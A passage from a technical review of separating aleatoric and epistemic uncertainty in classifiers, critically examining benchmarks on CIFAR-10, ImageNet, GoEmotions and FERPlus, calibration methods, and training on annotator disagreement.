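Each term also did well at the task meant for the other. The epistemic terms followed the human label entropy closely, and the aleatoric terms were almost always better than the epistemic ones at detecting corrupted photographs. De Jong and colleagues found something similar in a test that avoids the problem with blur. They left one class out of the training data and checked how well each term separated photographs of that class from photographs of familiar classes. For an ensemble on CIFAR-10, the epistemic term was higher for a photograph from the missing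 class than for one from a familiar class 70.1% of the time, and the aleatoric term was higher 68.9% of the time.

Mucsányi and colleagues tried up to fourteen ways of turning each method's output into a single score and kept the best, but almost all methods still had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with human label entropy. Even a perfect method would have a correlation below 1, because many photographs have tied entropies, but nobody knows how far below. The methods' rankings on this task were almost unrelated between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a rank correlation of 0.084, so a method that does well on one dataset may not do well on the other.

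The exception was the Mahalanobis method, which scores a photograph by its distance from the training data. It fits a Gaussian to the network's internal features for each class, measures how far a new photograph's features lie from the nearest Gaussian, and combines these distances across several layers. The score was the best detector of corrupted photographs and had no correlation with human label entropy. Its correlation with the entropy of a plain classifier's prediction was only 0.15. Mucsányi and colleagues see pairs like this as a promising way to get two separate estimates.

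That pair is less impressive than the low correlation suggests. Random numbers would also have a low correlation with the classifier's entropy, so the distance score must also do its own task well. It was the only method trained on corrupted photographs, and their corruption was as strong as in the test. Ensembles overtook it at the next strength, and at the two highest strengths it did worse than the plain classifier. It also did not predict the classifier's errors on ordinary photographs, which make up most of the unlabeled items in active learning.

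### Why the two terms rise together

Apart from the theoretical objections to the entropy measures, there is a simple mechanical reason for the correlation. With two labels, a network computes a raw score s for the first label relative to the second and converts it to the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose two networks always differ by 1 in their raw scores:

| Raw scores | Predictions for the first label | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
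|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.378 and 0.622 | 0.956 | 0.044 |
| 1.5 and 2.5 | 0.818 and 0.924 | 0.536 | 0.019 |
| 3.5 and 4.5 | 0.971 and 0.989 | 0.139 | 0.003 |

The networks' raw scores differ from one another by the same amount in every row, but the epistemic term is about 14 times as large in the first row as in the last. It falls along with the aleatoric term because the same difference in raw scores changes a probability near 0.5 much more than one near 1.

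A result from Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, makes this more general. They prove that with plenty of data and a model that can represent the truth, the mutual information for two labels is approximately

V / [2p(1 − p)]

in nats, where p is the true probability of the first label and V is the variance of the predicted probability. A small change in the raw score changes the probability by p(1 − p) times as much. If the raw scores have variance v, then V is about [p(1 − p)]²v, and the mutual information is about p(1 − p)v/2. For the same disagreement in raw scores, it is therefore highest for evenly split items, just as the aleatoric term is.

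Mucsányi and colleagues suspect a cause of this kind because both terms come from the same raw scores, while the distance score comes from other parts of the network. This isn't an error in the mutual information, because when two networks differ by a given amount in raw score, one label gives more information about which is right if the item is close to an even split. Even an accurate posterior could therefore produce correlated terms, so a high correlation is hard to interpret.

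### How much correlation is unavoidable

The true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties may also be correlated. Mucsányi and colleagues found that ambiguous photographs are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones, so a network is trained on fewer of them and should have higher epistemic uncertainty about them too.

To measure this effect, they correlated each method's epistemic estimates with the human label entropy instead of the estimated aleatoric term. The epistemic estimates came from a related decomposition, which splits the expected loss and has the human entropy itself as its aleatoric part. The highest correlation on ImageNet was 0.45, and they concluded that any correlation above 0.78 must be due to a failure of the decomposition.

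However, 0.45 is only the highest value among the methods tested, and it depends on the models' own epistemic estimates. It is too high if those estimates also respond to ambiguity, and too low if they are noisy. Noise in the human labels also lowers it. The best estimates of any kind reached 0.46 against the same labels, so the 0.45 may partly reflect a limit on how closely any estimate can match ImageNet-ReaL.

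De Jong and colleagues reject the comparison altogether. They write accurate estimates as the true uncertainties times a constant, plus independent errors:

uₐ = αUₐ + εₐ and uₑ = βUₑ + εₑ

The covariance of the estimates is then αβ times the covariance of the true uncertainties. If the true uncertainties are correlated, accurate estimates must be too, so we can't use a high correlation to tell a perfect pair of estimates from a useless one.

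This is correct, but under the same equations independent errors can only weaken a correlation, so estimates of this form are never more strongly correlated than the true uncertainties. A correlation of 0.99 requires either that the true uncertainties are almost perfectly correlated or that the two estimates share errors.

CIFAR-10 suggests which is more likely, because its reference labels come from about 50 votes per photograph. The highest correlation any method reached between its epistemic estimates and human entropy was 0.39, while that method's two entropy terms had a correlation above 0.99. Noise in the votes could explain that gap by itself only if the measured entropy had a correlation as low as about 0.4 with real ambiguity. This seems too low for 50 votes, although most of the photographs have nearly unanimous votes and are hard to rank. Shared errors probably account for much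 of the correlation, but the benchmark doesn't measure how much.

### Orthogonality instead of correlation

De Jong and colleagues propose a different test. Each estimate should change with the kind of uncertainty it is meant to measure (*consistency*), but not when only the other kind changes (*orthogonality*). Consistency alone is not enough, because total uncertainty rises with both kinds and would meet that requirement for either.

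The earlier benchmark used a similar idea. Mucsányi and colleagues defined the estimates as separate if the aleatoric estimate had a low correlation with true epistemic uncertainty and the epistemic estimate had a low correlation with true aleatoric uncertainty. They could not measure true epistemic uncertainty, so they compared the estimates with each other. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), which proposes epistemic scores for individual classes, also adopts orthogonality as the right criterion.

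A low correlation between the two estimates is also weak evidence that they measure different things. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) derives both estimates from the internal features of networks that detect objects in video. It reports correlations of at most 0.082 in absolute value and presents this as confirmation that the estimates are separate. It also reports that the aleatoric estimate was higher for poorly located objects and that the epistemic estimate fell with larger models. But two estimates can be uncorrelated across one set of images and still both change when someone adds training data.

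To test orthogonality, de Jong and colleagues change one kind of uncertainty at a time:

| Intervention | Steps | Aleatoric estimate should | Epistemic estimate should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on part of the data | 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | Stay the same | Fall as data is added |
| Randomly swap training labels | 0% to 100% of items, in steps of 10% | Rise with the noise | Stay the same |

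They retrain the model at each step and record its accuracy and its average estimates on the test data. Since the true uncertainties are unknown, they use the loss of accuracy to measure how much each intervention has changed them. Let ρ(u, size) be the correlation between an estimate and the loss of accuracy across dataset sizes, and ρ(u, noise) the same across noise levels. The *Uncertainty Disentanglement Error* is

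UDE = ¼ [ |ρ(uₐ, noise) − 1| + |ρ(uₑ, size) − 1| + |ρ(uₐ, size)| + |ρ(uₑ, noise)| ]

A perfect pair of estimates has an error of 0. If total uncertainty followed the loss of accuracy exactly, using it for both estimates would make all four correlations 1 and the error 0.5. Any method with an error of around 0.5 or higher is therefore no better than one that doesn't separate the two.

A weakness of this measure is that correlation does not reflect the size of a change. If accuracy falls in four equal steps, an epistemic estimate of 0.100, 0.101, 0.102 and 0.103 hardly changes, but it has a correlation of 1 with the loss of accuracy and so fails completely. An estimate of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 triples and then falls back, but it has a correlation of 0 and so passes.

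### Which methods come closest

De Jong and colleagues tested four ways of getting posterior samples on two sets of small images, a table of wine measurements, and a set of brain recordings. Besides dropout and ensembles of ten networks, they used DropConnect, which switches off individual connections instead of whole units, and Flipout, which draws weights from Gaussian distributions learned in training. They compared the entropy decomposition with *Gaussian logits*, an approach following Kendall and Gal in which the network predicts a mean and a variance for each raw score. The average variance is the aleatoric estimate, and the variance of the means across samples is the epistemic estimate.

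| Source of posterior samples | Average UDE, entropy decomposition | Average UDE, Gaussian logits |
|---|---|---|
| Flipout | 0.363 | 0.507 |
| Ensemble | 0.434 | 0.590 |
| DropConnect | 0.459 | 0.564 |
| Dropout | 0.460 | 0.729 |

The entropy decomposition did better in every row, but its advantage over the no-separation score of 0.5 is small. De Jong and colleagues call ensembles the best method, although Flipout has the lowest average error in their results. Dropout had the lowest error on both sets of images, at about 0.29. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, a dropout network's error was lowest when it switched off 60% of its units, but its accuracy began to fall once it switched off more than 50%.

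Most of the remaining error came from orthogonality. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's aleatoric estimate had a correlation of −0.90 with the loss of accuracy across dataset sizes, so it rose as the network got more data. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Wimmer and colleagues and of Mucsányi and colleagues, the estimate fell with more data. When Mucsányi and colleagues went from 10% to 100% of the training images, their ensemble's aleatoric term fell from 0.235 to 0.084, and its epistemic term fell from 0.161 to 0.037.

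The number of training passes may explain the difference. De Jong and colleagues trained for more passes on smaller datasets, so a network with 1% of the images saw each one a hundred times as often. Such a network can fit its few labels almost exactly and become confident, which lowers the average entropy. When they kept the number of passes fixed on an artificial dataset, the networks underfitted the small samples and gave higher aleatoric estimates. The aleatoric estimate therefore depends on the number of passes as well as the amount of data.

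The ImageNet experiment used three networks trained from scratch at each of four dataset sizes and four noise levels. The epistemic term came close to the ideal, with a correlation of 0.974 across dataset sizes and an absolute correlation of only 0.015 across noise levels. The aleatoric term followed label noise almost perfectly (0.999), but its absolute correlation across dataset sizes was 0.947 when it should have been zero. That correlation accounted for nearly all of the total error of 0.248. Two other ways of computing the terms from the same networks had errors of 0.407 and 0.419.

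This is the best evidence so far that mutual information can measure something separate from label noise on a large dataset. But it comes from a single run with four noise levels, and a correlation near zero over four points doesn't show that the estimate stayed constant.

It also doesn't contradict the high correlations in the earlier benchmark. Mucsányi and colleagues compared photographs within one trained model, while de Jong and colleagues compared averages between models. If every photograph's epistemic estimate is the same fraction of its aleatoric estimate, and that fraction shrinks as the training set grows, the two estimates rank photographs identically, but their averages can still respond differently to more data. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that good results for a dataset may not carry over to individual items, which active learning depends on.

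Random label swaps also differ from human disagreement because they affect clear and ambiguous photographs equally, whereas people's votes split on particular ones. De Jong and colleagues deliberately avoided using annotator votes as a reference, since people may disagree about an emotion in a face either because the face is ambiguous or because the emotion is identified by hard-to-find features that a better model could learn. A method can therefore pass their test even if its aleatoric estimate does not follow human disagreement on real items.

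### The effect of pretraining

Many classifiers start from a network already trained on other data. De Jong and colleagues took one network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned three copies on CIFAR-10. The error was 0.545, compared with 0.332 for their ensemble trained from scratch. Both correlations that should be zero were above 0.9, and the epistemic estimates were very small throughout.

The small estimates make sense given where an ensemble's disagreement comes from. Jain and Bates trained ensembles on reweighted versions of the same dataset to separate the mutual information due to the choice of data from that due to random initial weights and data order. Most of the mutual information came from the random weights and data order, and an ordinary ensemble captures only that part. Copies of one pretrained network start from the same weights, so they lose much of the variation that the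 epistemic term relies on.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining, because the ensemble trained from scratch also had a different architecture and ten members instead of three. Still, in the earlier ImageNet benchmark, Mucsányi and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet, and De Jong and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the benchmark's ImageNet and CIFAR-10 results differed. Pretraining can't explain the high correlations in general, since the CIFAR-10 networks were trained from scratch and their correlations were mostly higher.

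### Calibrating the two parts together

An ensemble can overstate one kind of uncertainty and understate the other. Temperature scaling of its average prediction can't correct this, because a single constant raises or lowers the total uncertainty everywhere. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, use two constants instead. If fₘ is the raw scores of network m and f̄ is their average over the ensemble, the adjusted scores are

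f′ₘ = [f̄ + c₂(fₘ − f̄)] / c₁

The constant c₁ makes every network more or less confident, which mainly changes the aleatoric part. The constant c₂ moves the networks further apart or closer together, which mainly changes the epistemic part. The method tries many pairs of values and keeps the pair that gives the networks' average prediction the lowest cross-entropy loss on held-out labels. It needs only the networks' outputs, so the networks don't have to be retrained.

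The two parts can't be adjusted entirely separately. For the evenly split item with raw scores of −0.5 and 0.5, setting c₂ to 2 and leaving c₁ at 1 changes the scores to −1 and 1. The epistemic term rises from 0.044 to 0.160 bits. Because the total is already at its maximum of 1 bit, the aleatoric term must fall from 0.956 to 0.840 bits.

Heiss and colleagues tested the method with ensembles of fine-tuned language models on six text classification datasets, each in a full version and a 10% version. The method lowered the loss of 50-model ensembles on all twelve versions. On most of them, five models with the two constants did better than 50 models with ordinary temperature scaling, while using about a tenth of the compute for prediction.

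After calibration, the 50-model ensembles had lower epistemic uncertainty with the full training data than with 10% of it on all six datasets, while their aleatoric uncertainty did not fall consistently. They therefore passed the dataset-size test, although with only two sizes, so pretrained networks don't always fail it. The models came from several families, including BERT, GPT-2 and T5, so they could differ more than copies of one network would.

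Better predictions do not prove that the division between the two parts is right. The loss depends only on the average prediction, so it cannot separate the two parts for a single item. The method can separate them only because it applies the same two constants to every item, and the networks disagree more on some items than on others. If the networks in an ensemble disagree too little on rare classes and too much on common ones, no single value of c₂ can correct both.

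## Emotion recognition in text and faces: whether the aleatoric estimate follows disagreement

An aleatoric estimate is easiest to check where people often disagree, and they disagree more about emotions than about what most photographs show. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that all raters gave the same answer for only 13.6% of the comments in GoEmotions, a widely used set of Reddit comments labeled by emotion. For another 6.3%, no two raters had a label in common.

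### GoEmotions and its class counts

*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) contains 58,009 short Reddit comments, which 82 people rated using 27 emotions and "neutral". Three people rated each comment, and two more were added if no two of the first three agreed on any label. The raters saw the text but not its author or forum. All were native English speakers from India, although Inoshita and Ueno describe them as based in the US. A model trained on these votes learns how this group reads Reddit comments, and another group might read them differently.

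Raters could choose several emotions for one comment. If three people all pick both gratitude and approval for a thank-you note, the entropy of their pooled labels is 1 bit even though nobody disagrees. The ImageNet photographs that have several correct labels pose the same problem.

Three to five votes are also far too few to measure one comment's label distribution over 28 categories, and entropy computed from them is too low on average. In *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, Inoshita (2026) makes the philosophical argument that if nobody can recover the distribution for a single comment, a system's high confidence is no evidence that it has. Inoshita concludes that the person who feels the emotion should have the final word on what it means.

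For their own classifier, Demszky and colleagues dropped every label that only one rater had chosen. This left 54,263 comments, 43,410 of them for training, and most later work uses this filtered set. It therefore lacks the comments with the most disagreement, the roughly 3,700 on which no two raters agreed.

The classes are very uneven. These are the five largest and five smallest in the training set:

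| Largest classes | Comments | Smallest classes | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 14,219 | Grief | 77 |
| Admiration | 4,130 | Pride | 111 |
| Approval | 2,939 | Relief | 153 |
| Gratitude | 2,662 | Nervousness | 164 |
| Annoyance | 2,470 | Embarrassment | 303 |

Neutral has about 185 times as many comments as grief, even though the researchers had tried to balance the emotions when they selected comments.

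Agreement also varied by emotion, and was highest for gratitude, admiration and amusement and lowest for grief and nervousness. Demszky and colleagues connect this to vocabulary, since "thanks" is a strong sign of gratitude, while few words are typical of grief or nervousness. More frequent emotions tended to have higher agreement, but raters agreed fairly well on fear, which is rare, and often disagreed on annoyance, which is common.

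### Sampling one layer of a frozen network

Inoshita and Ueno's 2026 experiment is the most direct test of the entropy decomposition on these comments. They kept the weights of RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million of them, fixed and trained only a linear layer with 21,532 weights. RoBERTa turns each comment into 768 numbers, and the linear layer converts these into 28 raw scores, one per label.

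The paper compares four ways of obtaining the layer: training a single layer, dropout, an ensemble of five layers, and cyclical Markov chain Monte Carlo, which is the method it proposes. The single layer is the simplest, but it has no epistemic term because there are no other layers' predictions to compare with its own. Each method ran three times with hard labels and three times with soft labels.

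The sampler works in cycles of K = 2,500 steps. At step t, the step size is

αₜ = (α₀/2) [1 + cos(π (t mod K)/K)]

The step size starts each cycle at α₀ = 0.0001 and falls smoothly towards zero. For the first three quarters of the cycle, the weights follow the gradient. By then the step size is down to about 15% of its starting value, and the sampler begins to add Gaussian noise at every step, as in the update rule for Markov chain sampling. It saves five versions of the layer in this phase, then the step size jumps back up and a new cycle begins. The sampler discards the first two of the eight cycles because the weights are still far from a good solution, which leaves 6 × 5 = 30 samples.

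The cross-entropy loss of a linear layer on frozen features is convex, so with a Gaussian prior on the weights the posterior has only one mode. Zhang and colleagues designed the cycles to explore several modes, using large steps to move between them, so anything the cycles contribute here must come from something else.

The samples also appear not to have converged. The average total entropy of the predictions fell from 1.31 nats with four cycles to 1.16 with eight and 1.04 with twelve, whereas a converged sampler would give about the same figure however long it ran. Tripling the variance of the added noise made no detectable difference (1.18 nats at both ends of the range). The predictions apparently depended more on how long the layer had trained than on the randomness that is supposed to represent the posterior. Inoshita and Ueno acknowledge the sensitivity to the number of cycles and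 base their main results on eight.

### A correlation over 23 emotions

Inoshita and Ueno compared uncertainty with disagreement emotion by emotion. They averaged the aleatoric estimate over the validation comments for each emotion and computed how often raters disagreed about that emotion. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two across the 23 categories with at least 30 comments.

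| Method | Correlation, soft labels | Correlation, hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| Single layer | 0.209 | 0.273 |
| Dropout | 0.250 | 0.308 |
| Ensemble | 0.290 | 0.359 |
| Cyclical sampler | 0.489 | 0.556 |

The sampler did best in both columns, and the paper concludes that its aleatoric uncertainty captures ambiguity inherent in the task. But all four methods had a higher correlation when trained on hard labels than on soft ones. Hard labels discard the votes, so the sampler's advantage can't come from learning how the raters split. Something else about the emotions must produce much of the correlation.

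Class size and vocabulary could plausibly explain the correlation. A network trained on 77 examples of grief, with few typical words to identify it, will probably spread its predictions over several emotions. Raters also disagree about grief, partly because it lacks typical words. A comment that contains "thanks" is easy for both the network and the raters. The aleatoric estimate and rater disagreement could therefore correlate across emotions even if the network had learned nothing about which comments people disagree on. The paper does not control for class size.

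With only 23 categories, the figures are also imprecise. The 95% interval runs from 0.10 to 0.78 for soft labels and from 0.14 to 0.84 for hard labels, and both intervals include every baseline. All methods share the same emotions, so the differences between them may be more certain than these intervals suggest. On the test comments, the sampler's correlations fell to 0.336 for soft labels and 0.417 for hard labels. A rank correlation over 23 categories has to exceed about 0.41 to differ from zero at the 5% level, so the soft-label result is not significant and the hard-label result barely is. Inoshita and Ueno attribute the drop to the small number of categories and warn against strong claims about the size of the correlation.

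To decide what to do with a particular comment, one needs to know how closely a model's uncertainty follows disagreement from comment to comment. Inoshita and colleagues measured this using total entropy. The rank correlation between prediction entropy and vote entropy was 0.471 for a RoBERTa model fully fine-tuned on GoEmotions. It was between 0.20 and 0.24 for four general language models without such training, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, even though each model answered 40 times per comment. The 0.471 is probably somewhat too high. The researchers deliberately included many comments with full agreement and many with none, which tends to strengthen a correlation. They also drew the comments from the whole dataset, so RoBERTa may have trained on some of them.

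### Distance from the raters' votes

The GoEmotions experiment also measured how far the predictions were from the votes, because a ranking can be right even when the probabilities are wrong. Its main measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is the epistemic term of the entropy decomposition with the raters' vote shares and the model's prediction treated as two predictions. The JSD is 0 bits if the two are identical and 1 bit if they have no label in common.

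With soft labels, the sampler's average JSD was 0.490 bits, compared with 0.528 for the ensemble, 0.535 for the single layer and 0.538 for dropout. No model could reach zero with so few votes. If a pool splits evenly over four emotions and three raters each pick one, even a perfect prediction has an average JSD of 0.27 bits from their votes. The fully trained RoBERTa reached 0.299 on its own selection of comments, which suggests that freezing the network reduced accuracy by far more than any choice of sampler could restore.

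The sampler did better than the baselines on JSD but worse on KL divergence, where it scored 2.33 and they scored between 1.51 and 1.54. The paper's appendix lists the KL figures as confirming the JSD result, but a higher divergence is worse. KL divergence is also the more informative measure, because all the models were trained to minimize a soft-label loss that equals the KL divergence plus a constant.

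The KL divergence and the JSD differ in how they treat a label to which the model gives almost no probability. Suppose one of three raters chooses "grief". If the model gives that label a probability of 0.05, the label adds 0.63 nats to the KL divergence, and if the probability is 0.001, it adds 1.94 nats. The label never adds more than 0.17 bits to the JSD, however low its probability. A model that often gives almost no probability to minority answers can therefore have a low JSD and a high KL divergence.

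Inoshita and Ueno found that the sampler, which came closest to the raters overall, came less close than a plain ensemble on the comments where raters disagreed most. These were the 1,544 validation comments, 28.5% of the total, that had needed extra raters. With hard labels, the sampler's JSD on these comments was about 0.02 bits higher than the ensemble's in a comparison over three runs. Its KL divergence was 2.5 to 3.0, against 1.34 to 1.41 for the baselines. The researchers attribute this to near-zero probabilities for the labels that a minority chose.

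### Overconfidence

The calibration results are consistent with this. Measured against the majority label, the sampler's expected calibration error was 0.193 with soft labels and 0.248 with hard ones, compared with 0.061 to 0.107 for the baselines. Inoshita and Ueno call the sampler's poor result a structural consequence of representing the raters faithfully, because a prediction that spreads its probability over several emotions can't also be confident in the top one. Baan and colleagues showed that even a perfect model of human votes would be miscalibrated by this measure.

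That explanation doesn't fit the temperature scaling results, which show that the sampler was overconfident. If its predictions had been too spread out for the majority label, the fitted constant would have been below 1, as it was for the baselines. The sampler's constant was 2.015 with soft labels and 2.752 with hard ones, which made its predictions less extreme. For example, if two labels' raw scores differ by 2, their probabilities are 88% and 12%, and dividing the scores by 2.015 changes these to 73% and 27%.

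| Method (soft labels) | Fitted constant | Calibration error, before and after | JSD from votes, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layer | 0.703 | 0.085 → 0.095 | 0.534 → 0.482 |
| Dropout | 0.678 | 0.104 → 0.085 | 0.537 → 0.479 |
| Ensemble | 0.686 | 0.107 → 0.078 | 0.527 → 0.470 |
| Cyclical sampler | 2.015 | 0.193 → 0.079 | 0.490 → 0.528 |

After the correction, all three baselines were closer to the raters than the sampler had been at its best. If every method is corrected in the same way, the sampler drops from first place to last. Its original advantage in JSD seems to have come from sharper predictions, and fitting one constant, which took minutes, improved the baselines by more than that advantage.

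Sharper predictions come closer to these votes partly because so few votes tend to be more concentrated than the pool they came from. The JSD also slightly favors sharper predictions. If a pool splits 60–40 between two emotions and three raters vote, the prediction with the lowest expected JSD is about (0.62, 0.38), whereas expected cross-entropy is lowest at exactly (0.6, 0.4).

The paper instead concludes from the table that agreement with the majority label and agreement with the raters' distribution are independent and that researchers should report both. Reporting both is sensible, but the two measures conflicted mainly in the sampler. For dropout and the ensemble, a single correction improved both.

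Temperature scaling also shows that the absolute size of an aleatoric estimate means little. It changed the entropy of every prediction but hardly affected which comments had the highest entropy, with rank correlations above 0.94 between the entropies before and after scaling. With the reservations above, a reader could use these estimates to sort comments by ambiguity, but not to measure how many bits of disagreement a comment contains.

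### Finding the model's mistakes

Uncertainty estimates can also flag predictions that are likely to be wrong. All four methods got 61% to 62% of the test comments wrong. Inoshita and Ueno measured the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. With total entropy as the measure of uncertainty, this probability was 69.8% for the sampler and about 68% for the baselines. As predictions were added from least to most uncertain, the error rate among those included so far averaged 46.3% for the sampler and 47.6% for the ensemble.

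The paper attributes its 69.8% result to combining aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but its appendix reports the same figure for the aleatoric term alone. Adding the epistemic term therefore made no measurable difference, and someone who wanted only to catch errors would have no reason to separate the two.

On its own, the sampler's epistemic term reached 63.9%, compared with 53.7% for dropout and 52.6% for the ensemble, where 50% is chance. The ensemble's low figure is unsurprising because the loss for a linear layer is convex, so five layers trained on the same data end up close to the same solution, and their remaining differences contain little information. The sampler's epistemic term contains some information, but BALD runs on the same dataset showed that it was not a good guide to which comments to label.

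### Ten votes per face

FERPlus, a set of small greyscale photographs of faces, allows a better check of individual items because each face has ten votes over eight emotion categories. Ten votes still give a rough estimate of disagreement, but with fewer categories they separate clear faces from ambiguous ones much better than three votes do for comments.

In *Characterizing Sources of Uncertainty to Proxy Calibration*, Ghandeharioun, Eoff and colleagues (2019) used a network with dropout to classify these faces. They measured disagreement by the probability that two votes on the same face differ. Disagreement had a correlation of 0.301 with the aleatoric term and −0.027 with the epistemic term, and the second correlation did not differ significantly from zero. This is consistent with the separation that the theory calls for, but the network classified only 57% of the faces correctly, and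 its epistemic term was of little use for finding errors. Setting aside the quarter of faces with the highest epistemic uncertainty raised accuracy by half a percentage point, while doing the same with aleatoric uncertainty raised it by more than five points.

The epistemic term did have some of its highest values on unusual faces, including those of people with dark skin, one turned to the side and one very brightly lit. Raters nearly all agreed on some of these faces. The researchers suspected that the cause was the pretraining data, photographs of mostly white celebrities. They showed only a handful of examples, so this is weak evidence of what the term measured.

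In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) used a much stronger model on FERPlus. They first tried cyclical sampling on a frozen network, as in their GoEmotions experiment, but its epistemic estimates did not respond to unfamiliar images. So they trained five copies of DINOv2 in full, each with a different random seed and data order. The ensemble classified 85.7% of the test faces correctly.

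Disagreement was defined as the share of votes that did not go to the top label. On 3,563 test faces, its rank correlation with the aleatoric term was 0.657, with a 95% interval of 0.637 to 0.677. This is much stronger evidence than the GoEmotions result, because it compares thousands of faces instead of 23 averages. All five networks were trained on hard labels, so they learned which faces are ambiguous from the majority label alone. This is possible because similar ambiguous faces have different majority labels, and a network that can't distinguish those faces has to split its probability between the labels.

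The epistemic term, however, had a correlation of 0.586 with the same disagreement. The intervals do not overlap, so the aleatoric term does follow the votes better, but the difference is small for two quantities that are supposed to measure different things. One likely cause, which also explains the ImageNet correlations, is that the same difference in raw scores produces more mutual information near an even split. Hard labels may also contribute, because when nearly identical faces have opposite labels, each network can draw the boundary between them in a different place.

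### Corrupted faces

The other half of the FERPlus study tested whether the epistemic term responds to unfamiliar input. The researchers corrupted the test faces in eleven ways, such as adding noise, blurring them or covering the middle, and checked how often a corrupted face had higher uncertainty than a clean one. They compared the ensemble's two terms with the uncertainty from a single network trained on the vote shares.

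| Score | Correlation with disagreement | Ranks a corrupted face above a clean one |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric term, ensemble | 0.657 | 58.7% |
| Epistemic term, ensemble | 0.586 | 59.9% |
| Single network trained on vote shares | 0.671 | 52.6% |

Each term performed better than the other at its own task, the epistemic term by 1.2 percentage points. The single network's estimate followed disagreement slightly better than the ensemble's aleatoric term and took a fifth of the compute, so an ensemble is worth the extra compute only if its epistemic term adds useful information.

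The epistemic term did help detect severe corruption. At the highest strength, across five of the eleven corruption types, it was higher for the corrupted face 69.9% of the time, compared with 66.3% for a score based on one network's confidence. Its advantage was largest for pixelated and noisy images, but it did worse than the confidence score when the middle of the face was covered. It was also higher for photographs of things other than faces than for ordinary faces 75.4% of the time, but only 53.8% of the time for faces from a different collection. Inoshita and Ueno regard this last result as desirable because the second collection resembles the first, but the ensemble's accuracy fell from about 86% to 71% on those faces, so a warning would have been useful.

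The researchers propose using the two kinds of uncertainty for different decisions. A system would reject images with high epistemic uncertainty as unfamiliar and report faces with high aleatoric uncertainty as ambiguous. In a test with equal numbers of clean and corrupted faces, they set the epistemic threshold to reject 70% of the corrupted ones. The system then kept 18.0% of the ambiguous clean faces, compared with 9.8% when it used a single network's confidence.

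They correctly present this as an improvement by a factor of 1.8, but rejecting images at random until 70% of the corrupted ones were gone would have kept 30% of the ambiguous faces. On the summary measure for this task, where random rejection scores 0.5, the epistemic term scored 0.424 and confidence 0.376. Averaging over 30 seeds raised the epistemic term's score to 0.492, still no better than chance. Ambiguous clean faces evidently had epistemic estimates at least as high as those of many corrupted faces, as one would expect from a correlation of 0.586 with disagreement.

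Neither term stayed constant while the other changed. Inoshita and Ueno note that both rose when they corrupted the images, and they claim only a "conditional" separation, in which each term responds more strongly to its own kind of uncertainty. The figures support the weak form of that claim.

Training on progressively larger datasets would better test whether the estimates measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The FERPlus study describes no experiment that varies the amount of training data, although Inoshita later cited it as showing that aleatoric uncertainty does not shrink as data grow. In the CIFAR-10 experiments that did vary the amount, the aleatoric estimate changed, so there is no reason to assume that it would stay constant for faces.

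### Training on the disagreement itself

If the aleatoric estimate follows disagreement only loosely when it is a by-product, one can train a model to predict disagreement directly. The simplest way is to train on soft labels, which worked well for the single network in the table. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) reports that soft targets weighted by emotion intensity brought predicted probabilities closer to the raters' labels, without necessarily making the chosen labels more accurate.

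Soft labels don't record the number of votes. A 2–1 vote and a 20–10 vote give the same target, although the second is much better evidence of a real split. *Predicting Human Disagreement for Calibrated Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) trains on the vote counts for video clips of faces. Its network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two labels, and the loss is the negative log-probability of the ten observed votes under that distribution.

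With two labels, a uniform belief about the share θ and a firm belief that θ is 0.5 both predict the next vote at 50–50. But ten "yes" votes in a row have a probability of 1/11, or about 9%, under the uniform belief and about 0.1% under the firm one. Training on vote counts can therefore help a network distinguish clips on which people disagree from a mixture of clear "yes" and clear "no" clips that it can't tell apart, as the second doctor's opinion did for the X-rays. The same paper tested four existing video models and found them well calibrated where raters agreed but increasingly overconfident as disagreement grew. It also trained a separate output to predict the entropy of the votes.

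*Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (Khalin, Zaychenkova and colleagues, 2026) uses two ensembles to estimate epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The first trains on hard labels, and the variance of its predictions is the epistemic part. The second starts from copies of the first and continues training on the shares of experts' votes, and its average p(1 − p) is the aleatoric part. On four medical tasks, the sum of the two parts was between 7% and 50% better than the next best method at identifying cases that a person should check. This comparison measures how well a method finds errors, so it does not show whether the two parts are separate.

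Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, use separate parts of a model to estimate epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The model first predicts intermediate concepts, such as whether a restaurant review praises the food, and then uses these to predict the final label. Five small networks predict the concepts, and the variance between their predictions is the epistemic estimate. A further output, trained on the raters' disagreement, gives the aleatoric estimate. The researchers argue that the two estimates cannot collapse into one score because different weights produce them. The estimates may still contain overlapping information, since both rely on the same frozen language model.

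On restaurant reviews, the aleatoric estimate had a rank correlation of 0.785 with the rate at which raters marked a concept as "unknown", compared with 0.356 without the dedicated output. Raters chose "unknown" for 52% of all labels and about 75% of those for noise level. This rate doesn't quite measure disagreement, because every rater can answer "unknown" when a review never mentions noise. A model can therefore score well on this target by detecting what the text leaves out.

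On GoEmotions, which has no such shortcut, the same design reached a correlation of only 0.198, compared with 0.076 to 0.118 for the baselines that weren't trained on disagreement. Some of the shortfall must come from having only three raters on most comments. With so few votes, chance decides much of the observed disagreement, so even a perfect estimate of the rater pool's label distribution would match it only loosely.

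## Choosing what to label when annotators disagree

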